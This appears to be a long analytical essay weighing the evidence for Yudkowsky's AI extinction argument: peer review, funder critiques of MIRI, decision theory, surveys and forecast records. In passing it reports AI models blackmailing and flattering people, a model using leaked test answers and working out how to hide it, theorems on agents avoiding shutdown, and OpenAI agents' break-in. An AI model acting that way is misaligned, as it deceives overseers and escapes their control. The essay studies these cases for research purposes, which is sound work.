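Peer review is noisy, but it still separates better papers from worse ones to some extent. In 2021 a paper that one committee had accepted was more than three times as likely to be accepted by the other as a paper that the first had rejected. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the typical accepted paper ranked better than 75% of submissions and the typical rejected one better than 38%, and they conclude that "It is not a lottery". Cortes and Lawrence found that review in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Scores did not predict citations among accepted papers, perhaps partly because all of those papers had scored fairly well, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. The grant committees that Li and Agha studied had shown no such skill at identifying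 weak work.

Referees also find real mistakes, though unreliably. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

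Several unreliable referees are more likely to catch an error than one. If three referees each had a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular error, as in the *BMJ* test, and worked independently, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one noticed it. Such review is a poor guarantee of soundness, but it is much better than no review for a text that asks governments to stop a whole industry.

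Because peer review is noisy, a single rejection would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared in other good venues, and he could also resubmit his elsewhere. For the same reason, his critics should not treat acceptance as proof, and readers would still need to check an accepted paper on AI risk.

### Critics who publish in the press

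Many attacks on the extinction argument have not passed peer review either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that scepticism about existential risk from AI appears mostly in interviews, opinion pieces, blogs and social media posts. They cite remarks by Timnit Gebru at a conference, by Melanie Mitchell in a newspaper interview and by Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. They found hardly any scholarly work that set out the sceptics' position systematically. One of the few exceptions was a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

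A reader who discounts *AGI Ruin* because no referee approved it should be just as wary of a newspaper column that calls extinction a fantasy. But the critics' lack of review doesn't make up for Yudkowsky's. If neither side's case has been independently reviewed, a reader who can't judge the arguments has less reason to trust either. Yudkowsky also needs better support than most of his critics do, because he asks for more.

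Swoboda and colleagues say that scholars such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark have published extensively on the danger of superintelligence, while the sceptics have largely stayed out of the academic literature. If so, it is also hard for Yudkowsky to maintain that academia is too conformist to publish people who think AI could kill everyone.

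## What outside experts have made of the work

No journal peer-reviewed *AGI Ruin*, but outsiders have examined other work by Yudkowsky and his institute in detail. A charity evaluator reviewed the institute's arguments in 2012, computer scientists read some of its mathematics in 2016, and a philosophy journal peer-reviewed his and Soares's theory of rational choice. Most of these readers were unimpressed. But nobody asked the computer scientists or the philosophers whether AI would kill everyone, so evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere.

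### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute's representatives said its biggest supporters were probably Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The representatives said Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal and had found nobody.

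This did not persuade Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. The following year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he told donors that withholding their money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. He was not an AI researcher and had long kept quiet because he assumed others were better qualified to judge. But he had read most of what the institute had published and thought its supporters were wrong to dismiss his objections as a layman's mistakes.

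At the time, the institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a system powerful enough to reshape the world, with goals close enough to human wishes that people would like the result. Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. He put the chance of a disaster at more than 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that such a system was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

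Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful, and could even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He found almost nothing in the institute's writing to explain why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

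Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked, because it seemed to need a sudden jump to a machine far better than people at everything. He thought specialised AI might first change the world so much that a theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. That was only one possibility he considered, but he thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's idea of Friendly goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

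He also saw "no qualifications or achievements" that suited the institute's staff to the problem. He thought the institute should have won better endorsements if it had argued such momentous claims well. He had never seen Thiel publicly agree with its specific views and suspected that Thiel did not hold them. He enjoyed the Sequences, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that their author can play. He complained that when people rejected the institute's arguments, it tended to blame their poor reasoning instead of sharpening the arguments.

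After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had not explained in "clear argumentative writing". One complaint concerned a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the annual budget was $541,080. In a longer reply, Muehlhauser admitted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. Neither he nor Yudkowsky accepted Karnofsky's argument about tools. Yudkowsky thought a powerful tool would be nearly as hard to make safe as an agent, and Muehlhauser pointed out that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

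Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since companies soon began turning their chatbots into agents. The last step of Yudkowsky's present argument, that there is no second try, is very close to his critic Karnofsky's earlier warning about betting the world on a theory with no chance to experiment. Karnofsky has also grown more worried, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his p(doom) as 50%.

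### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, and MIRI had spent about three years doing technical research full-time. Before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Four technical advisers read them: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed all but one, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

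One of the papers dealt with programs that reason about themselves. A self-improving program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version was safe. That version would have to check its own successor, and so on. Kurt Gödel's theorems imply that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust every proof made in its own system. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software that avoids this problem for any fixed number of generations, but each additional generation requires a stronger assumption about infinite sets.

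The other four results concerned "logical uncertainty". Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even when nobody has had time to find the proof. MIRI wanted rules for reasoners with limited time. One paper gave a method that respects logic, so that claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. Another gave a method that learns from patterns, so that after enough digits of π it would assign the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to it being 3.

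Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was the self-reasoning paper. Its outside reviewer, in the foundation's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), calls it exceptionally well written and estimates that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". That adviser expected real AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and only a little on formal proof.

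The advisers compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This was a serious criticism because all of today's leading systems come from deep learning.

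Despite "strong reservations", Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. Its staff were unsure of their verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to judge such unusual work and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. They credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. They also hoped the money would draw more people into the field and wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its senior staff had given to the review.

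A sympathetic funder had reservations about MIRI's manner as well as its mathematics. It thought MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had led some mainstream AI researchers to dismiss the alignment problem or avoid working on it in case people associated them with MIRI. The funder talked to those researchers but had no survey to support this impression, which predates the TIME article by more than six years.

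MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the Open Philanthropy Project's reviews of its work were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were reasonable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered them one by one. One outside reviewer, who had only glanced at some of MIRI's papers, had called its researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't fit the field's established methods. He agreed that neither of the two papers on probability was very compelling by itself, but said they mattered because their two simple methods clashed, and trying to combine them had led MIRI to a better result, logical induction.

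Before the review, Soares predicted that the outsiders would probably not be impressed. His prediction came true, but it doesn't help MIRI much, because reviewers would be unimpressed whether the work was important but hard to appreciate or just unimportant.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. The foundation had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Such a chance can justify a grant,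 because one big enough success can make up for many failures.

### A theory of rational choice at the journals

TIME introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, says Yudkowsky regards it as his main area of research. A philosophy journal asked Schwarz to referee "Functional Decision Theory", a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and he later published much of his report, which is unusual for a referee.

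Functional decision theory is easiest to explain with a puzzle. A demon who is very good at predicting people puts $1,000 in one transparent box. She puts $1 million in a second transparent box only if she has predicted that you will leave the first one behind. You can see money in both boxes. Under causal decision theory, the most popular standard account, you consider the effects of your choice. The money is already there, so you should take both boxes. Under functional decision theory, you ask what would have happened if your way of making decisions recommended each option. If it recommended taking both boxes, the demon would probably have foreseen this and left the second one empty. You should therefore take only the second box, and people who reason this way usually leave with $1 million.

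In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that the theory's advice is sometimes "insane". Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under the theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so that benefit is no longer available. But he did not think his disagreement was a reason to reject the paper he reviewed, since he is rarely convinced by the journal papers he reads. He recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems.

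His report concentrated on gaps in the reasoning:

- Yudkowsky and Soares often confused what would happen if you took one box with what would happen if their theory recommended taking one box. If you can see that a box is empty and you take it, you get an empty box.
- Their theory asks you to imagine that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not in fact give. They did not explain how to work out probabilities under such an impossible supposition. In ordinary mathematics a false statement implies everything, so the second box would contain $1 million and also contain nothing.
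- They said they could easily adapt a well-known theorem that derives a version of causal decision theory from simple rules about preferences. Schwarz showed that their theory seems to break conditions that the theorem requires.
- They repeatedly wrote that people who follow their theory do better, but this depends on how one measures success. Someone who is already facing the blackmailer does much better by paying.

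Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves described the problem of impossible suppositions as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz, who had read the paper and admires many of Yudkowsky's blog posts, agreed that it made a significant point.

The theory did reach a leading journal by another route when *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The title comes from a puzzle in which Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or flee, and will be waiting wherever you go. Causal decision theory gives no stable advice, because the more likely you are to choose one option, the better the other looks. Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and his collaboration with Soares shows that journals will publish MIRI's unusual ideas when someone writes them up to the field's standards. This supports Muehlhauser's side of the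 2012 dispute about papers.

Functional decision theory has not gained general acceptance since its publication. William MacAskill observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many rationalists take the theory and its variants very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not, and that the academics had said little about it in public. The extinction argument does not need functional decision theory, so Schwarz's objections do not affect any of its six steps. They are more relevant to how much readers should trust Yudkowsky's confidence. Schwarz was a referee willing to publish views he disagreed with, and he found that important parts of the argument for the theory were missing, in a field Yudkowsky considers his own.

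### The extinction argument in academic journals

A superintelligence might kill everyone even if MIRI's mathematics is useless. Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. Yet Christiano and Amodei take the danger seriously without relying on MIRI's theorems. In the estimates that *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects, Christiano puts the risk of catastrophe at 46% and Amodei at 10 to 25%.

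Scholars have begun to test individual steps of the extinction argument in refereed papers. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than any human. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that growth can stall when a single input runs short, that hardware has physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance at tasks such as chess. He concludes that the best philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't overcome these reasons for doubt.

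Chalmers argued in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010 that if people can build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves, it should be better than they are at designing AI, and so able to build one that is more intelligent still. The journal later published a series of commentaries and his reply, which is much the kind of exchange Thorstad wants.

Harder problems do not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion, because the supply of researchers could grow too. If AI does the research, every improvement adds to the effort going into the next one. Progress speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the AI's ability to do research, and slows down if it less than doubles it. Thorstad's historical examples come mostly from periods when humans did the work, so they are only partial evidence about what would happen if AI did it. MIRI's staff also deny that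 their argument needs an explosion. If they are right, Thorstad has weakened the case for one route to disaster but not for the others.

Other refereed papers deal with the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments where an agent can be switched off, most possible goals make it best for the agent to stay on and keep its options open. This supports the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument. However, the theorem applies to perfect planners with goals drawn from every possibility, whereas companies train AI on particular tasks.

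Dmitri Gallow got more mixed results in *Instrumental Divergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. He also imagined agents with random desires and found that they would tend to protect those desires, leave less to chance and prefer choices that gave them more options later. But he found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe. Neither paper justifies near-certainty, though both treat the danger as a respectable subject for research.

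Most peer-reviewed work on AI safety is about risks other than extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, found by searching two large databases and following references from 11 influential papers, and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled images. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, comes closest to MIRI's concerns because it includes agents that can change their own code or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction shuts out researchers who do useful work for other reasons.

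The review's method partly explains its result. The search excluded LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people like Yudkowsky publish, included only the most influential preprints, and ended in November 2023. The review therefore shows that he speaks for a small part of the refereed field, but a count of topics can't show whether that part is right.

### What AI researchers believe

Thousands of AI researchers have given an opinion on extinction risk, but few have formally reviewed an argument about it. The most famous collective statement came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 2%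 could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 90%. The signatures showed that eminent researchers took the possibility seriously, but not that they agreed with Yudkowsky about how likely it was.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey later that year, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and heard back from 2,778. One version of their main question asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave large estimates. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

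These two averages also limit how many respondents could have agreed with MIRI. With a mean of 16.2%, at most 18% of respondents could have given an estimate of 90% or higher, even if everyone else had answered zero. The true share must be smaller, since many people gave estimates between zero and 90%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about the survey's links to effective altruist money and the framing of its questions. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, replied to several such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Those who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so it is unlikely that people strongly worried about AI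 produced the result. Still, only 15% of the people Grace contacted took part, and she says the answers are rough guesses and probably not reliable forecasts.

How participants are selected can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard. The audience's median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, and the paper lists these people's choice to attend as one likely reason.

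O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, and only 3% mentioned existential risk. One of the team, Karanam, presented the survey as a contrast to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But the 3% reflects what is on researchers' minds, while the 5% is how likely they think extinction is when someone asks. A researcher can give that 5% estimate and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The response rate was also only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own rival survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the answers date from summer 2024, before the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

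Opinion may already have been shifting by then. The median estimate was at least 10% in the 2024 survey that Alexander cited to argue against the idea of a corporate plot.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports more recent figures from a panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years of its start. Its median estimate for such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

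| Survey | Answers collected | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | Concerns about AI, in respondents' own words | 3% mentioned existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |

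These results can't show a trend because the questions are so different. Losing a tenth of humanity is less severe than extinction, so the panel's estimates for extinction should be smaller. However, the panel's question leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Grace and colleagues included.

Comparing any of them with MIRI's 90% also needs care, because MIRI assumes that companies keep pushing towards superintelligence and governments do little, whereas the 2023 question covered every possible future. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one-in-four chance that anyone will ever build a superintelligence, and that AI can cause extinction in no other way. If that researcher's overall estimate of extinction is 5%, their estimate for a future in which someone does build one must be 20%. The gap between MIRI and the typical researcher is therefore smaller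 than it looks from the headline numbers, but still large.

The surveys are good evidence that the danger is not a fringe concern. A passenger would want to hear more if the typical aircraft engineer saw a 5% chance of a crash. The surveys are equally good evidence that near-certainty is a minority view among people who build AI. Individual estimates follow the same pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's as above 95% and Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%, with most of the others between 10% and 50%. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

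Surveys can't show who is right, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting humanity's future. Many researchers also haven't heard the argument they are implicitly judging. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning about the argument convinces people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

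In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasons and conclusions that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast gave about AI, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk of extinction at 99.9%, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, however, and the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

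## Whether the forecasts can be tested and how they have fared

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, so more facts about today's systems will help settle their dispute only if their theories predict different facts. Yudkowsky and his opponents have both made forecasts that have since been tested, although some critics argue that his theory predicts nothing that anyone could check before the world ended. Both camps also have something to explain about a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

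### The charge that no evidence could refute the theory

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering no theory that data could refute. The three founded an AI company, Mechanize, and open their essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know how present training methods shape an AI's goals, and Barnett and colleagues think anyone who knows this should be able to predict something about existing AI. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

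The book's online supplement comes closest to such a prediction. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by an Anthropic model, flattery by ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They write that these cases fit their theory that AI develops "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are human vices, and that chatbots seldom display them. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

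Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness proves little, because its makers trained it to seem friendly and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague of trying to poison people because she brings home-made cookies to the office. The comparison is a little unfair, because people trust the colleague based on what they know about human beings and the many home-made cookies they have eaten without harm. Nobody has that kind of experience with an AI that could kill people without facing consequences.

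In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also thinks some current AI behaviour is alien, such as GPT-4o's tendency to dwell on spirals, and adds that human drives in an AI would be little comfort, since the Germans who followed Hitler had them too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Mechanize essay similarly argued that any human who became superintelligent would be dangerous.

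This is probably the best reply, because the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI's aims conflict with human survival, even if those aims are familiar. But the reply also weakens his case for extinction in particular. An AI with human motives might cheat or enslave people, but it would be more likely than a truly alien one to want some of them around.

Barnett and colleagues also object to the book's comparison of training with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which stores little information and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains an AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think it resembles a child's upbringing more than evolution, and that upbringing has fairly predictable results. For example, children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. S.K. replies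 that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly but less effectively.

Both sides are inconsistent about what counts as evidence. Barnett and colleagues say that friendly chatbots are a problem for the theory, but if so, the theory predicts something and they are wrong to call it unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares can't both count MechaHitler in their favour and treat years of polite service from chatbots as no evidence, because an observation supports a theory only if its absence would have counted at least slightly against it.

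### What would change the odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how much polite service should count. Start with even odds between the doom theory and a rival theory on which present methods produce reasonably safe AI. Suppose that the doom theory gives a probability of 0.90 to "AI behaves well in tests", because an AI too weak to win would mostly behave, and that the rival gives it 0.95. When AI does behave well, the odds on the doom theory change as follows:

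1 × (0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 0.95

Good behaviour lowers the probability of doom only slightly, from 50% to 48.6%. Bad behaviour would double the odds and raise the probability to 67%, because bad behaviour is twice as likely under the theory that predicts doom (0.10) as under the other theory (0.05).

Ten good results in a row would lower the probability to about 37% if they were independent. But an AI that behaves well because it can't yet win will do so in all ten tests, so the later tests add little evidence.

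To change the odds much, researchers need an observation that is far more likely under one theory than the other. One example would be an AI that could probably escape its makers' control and believes that nobody is watching, yet passes up the chance month after month. If the probability of this is 0.20 under the doom theory and 0.90 under the rival, a starting probability of doom of 50% would fall to 18% if the AI passed up the chance and rise to 89% if it took it.

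These numbers are invented, and the difficulty is surviving long enough to make such an observation and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive test comes only when an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, however slowly it gains that strength. Barnett and colleagues, like Collier, expect many useful tests before then. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but could not conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend time at a similar, intermediate level of power.

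Researchers may also be able to learn an AI's aims without giving it a chance to win. Alexander describes an example in *The Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking, and a tool Anthropic was using to translate the model's internal activity into words showed it working out how to cover its tracks. Better tools of this kind could provide evidence about an AI's aims that its good behavior cannot.

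When two theories make the same predictions, the evidence favours neither, and the optimistic theory is as hard to test as the pessimistic one. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post that is optimistic about gradual improvement, accepts that arguments for extinction could be unfalsifiable and still correct. A person's view then depends largely on what they believed to begin with and how far they trust theory. But if the evidence so far favours neither theory, MIRI's estimate of 90% has to rest almost entirely on its reasoning.

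Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its moves. But people can predict this because Stockfish has already beaten so many strong players. Superintelligence has no such record, so it makes sense to look at how well the people making predictions about it have done on other questions.

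### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

After the "death with dignity" post, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He worried that Yudkowsky's certainty was making newcomers more frightened than they needed to be.

The oldest forecast comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. He guessed that nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected people to misuse it and destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. By 2001 Yudkowsky apparently thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". To build it, the institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose documentation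 promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve.

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described the most likely path to advanced AI as "a brain in a box in a basement". A few programmers would have some deep insights and write a program clever enough to rewrite itself, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. Modern AI has needed enormous amounts of both. Hanson did not foresee the details either, and he praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

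The nanotechnology forecast is weak evidence about Yudkowsky today, because he was very young when he made it and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still thinks it relevant because, like Yudkowsky's present view, it was a very confident prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The 2008 forecast is more damaging because it concerned AI, and Yudkowsky was by then in his late twenties and had worked on the subject for years. It was also central to his case at the time, which usually began with a sudden takeoff.

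In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that AI could be built in a basement with little hardware. MIRI's argument no longer depends on that prediction, but the error still matters for policy. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose relies on monitoring large collections of advanced chips, which can work only because AI turned out to need so much hardware.

Garfinkel admitted that he deliberately chose bad forecasts and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He had not read some of the texts in full, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. After a long discussion, he wrote that he should have either dropped or more explicitly defended his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky.

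Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the strongest reply in the comments. He said people who do pioneering work always have mixed records, and most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He pointed out that effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list. It is only moderately good evidence, because many of them learned the subject from Yudkowsky.

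Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his views substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight and gives his own figure the other 70%. The result is about 20%, twice Ngo's own estimate and far below Yudkowsky's.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that exact probabilities matter a lot to funders. He took Yudkowsky to be about 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone. At that probability, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50%, it matters in half of them. A funder who accepted the 50% figure would therefore value that work about 5,000 times as much as one who accepted 99.99%.

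Ngo is right that Yudkowsky deserved to be heard, as later events have shown. But people who quote his near-certainty are relying on the exact number, and Shah's objection applies to that number. Ngo, who defended Yudkowsky's record most warmly in this exchange, agreed that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident.

### Pinker's doubts about language models

Sceptics have made mistakes too. In his letter answering Pinker's four arguments, Alexander reviewed Pinker's comments on the language models of the day and complained that Pinker kept expecting progress to stop. Alexander said this began in 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

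In 2022 Alexander and Pinker debated with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an OpenAI model more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI still could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

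Alexander collected his opponent's mistakes, much as Garfinkel collected Yudkowsky's, so his list is no fairer a sample. Pinker's remark about exponential improvement is also too vague to judge without an agreed measure. Still, Pinker thought that language models had deep limits, and they passed the ones he named within a few years.

Pinker and Yudkowsky disagree about the risk of extinction, but both underestimated how much AI would improve with scale. Yudkowsky expected a few brilliant insights to matter more than computing power, and Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of smaller ones. Pinker's errors concern only the first step of the extinction argument, that AI will surpass humans. They are a reason to give less weight to his next prediction that AI will reach a limit, but they don't show that he is wrong about what goals a more capable AI would have.

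### "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", the scenario that Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is easier to test because it gives months for its main events. It predicts an AI that writes software better than any human in March 2027, one that outperforms the best human AI researchers in September, and superintelligence by the end of that year. In the worse of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down and people keep control.

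AI 2027 called 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, which makes 2027 the most likely year even though there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives at some other time. If AGI came in 2029, the forecast would have been a little early but not badly wrong. The authors also don't necessarily expect the fatal ending, and Alexander thinks extinction is less likely than not.

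None of those dates had come by December 2026, so the scenario's central claims about superhuman programmers, automated research and superintelligence remain untested. Readers can check the first of these claims within a few months. The killing in 2030, which depends on everything before it, can't be tested in advance.

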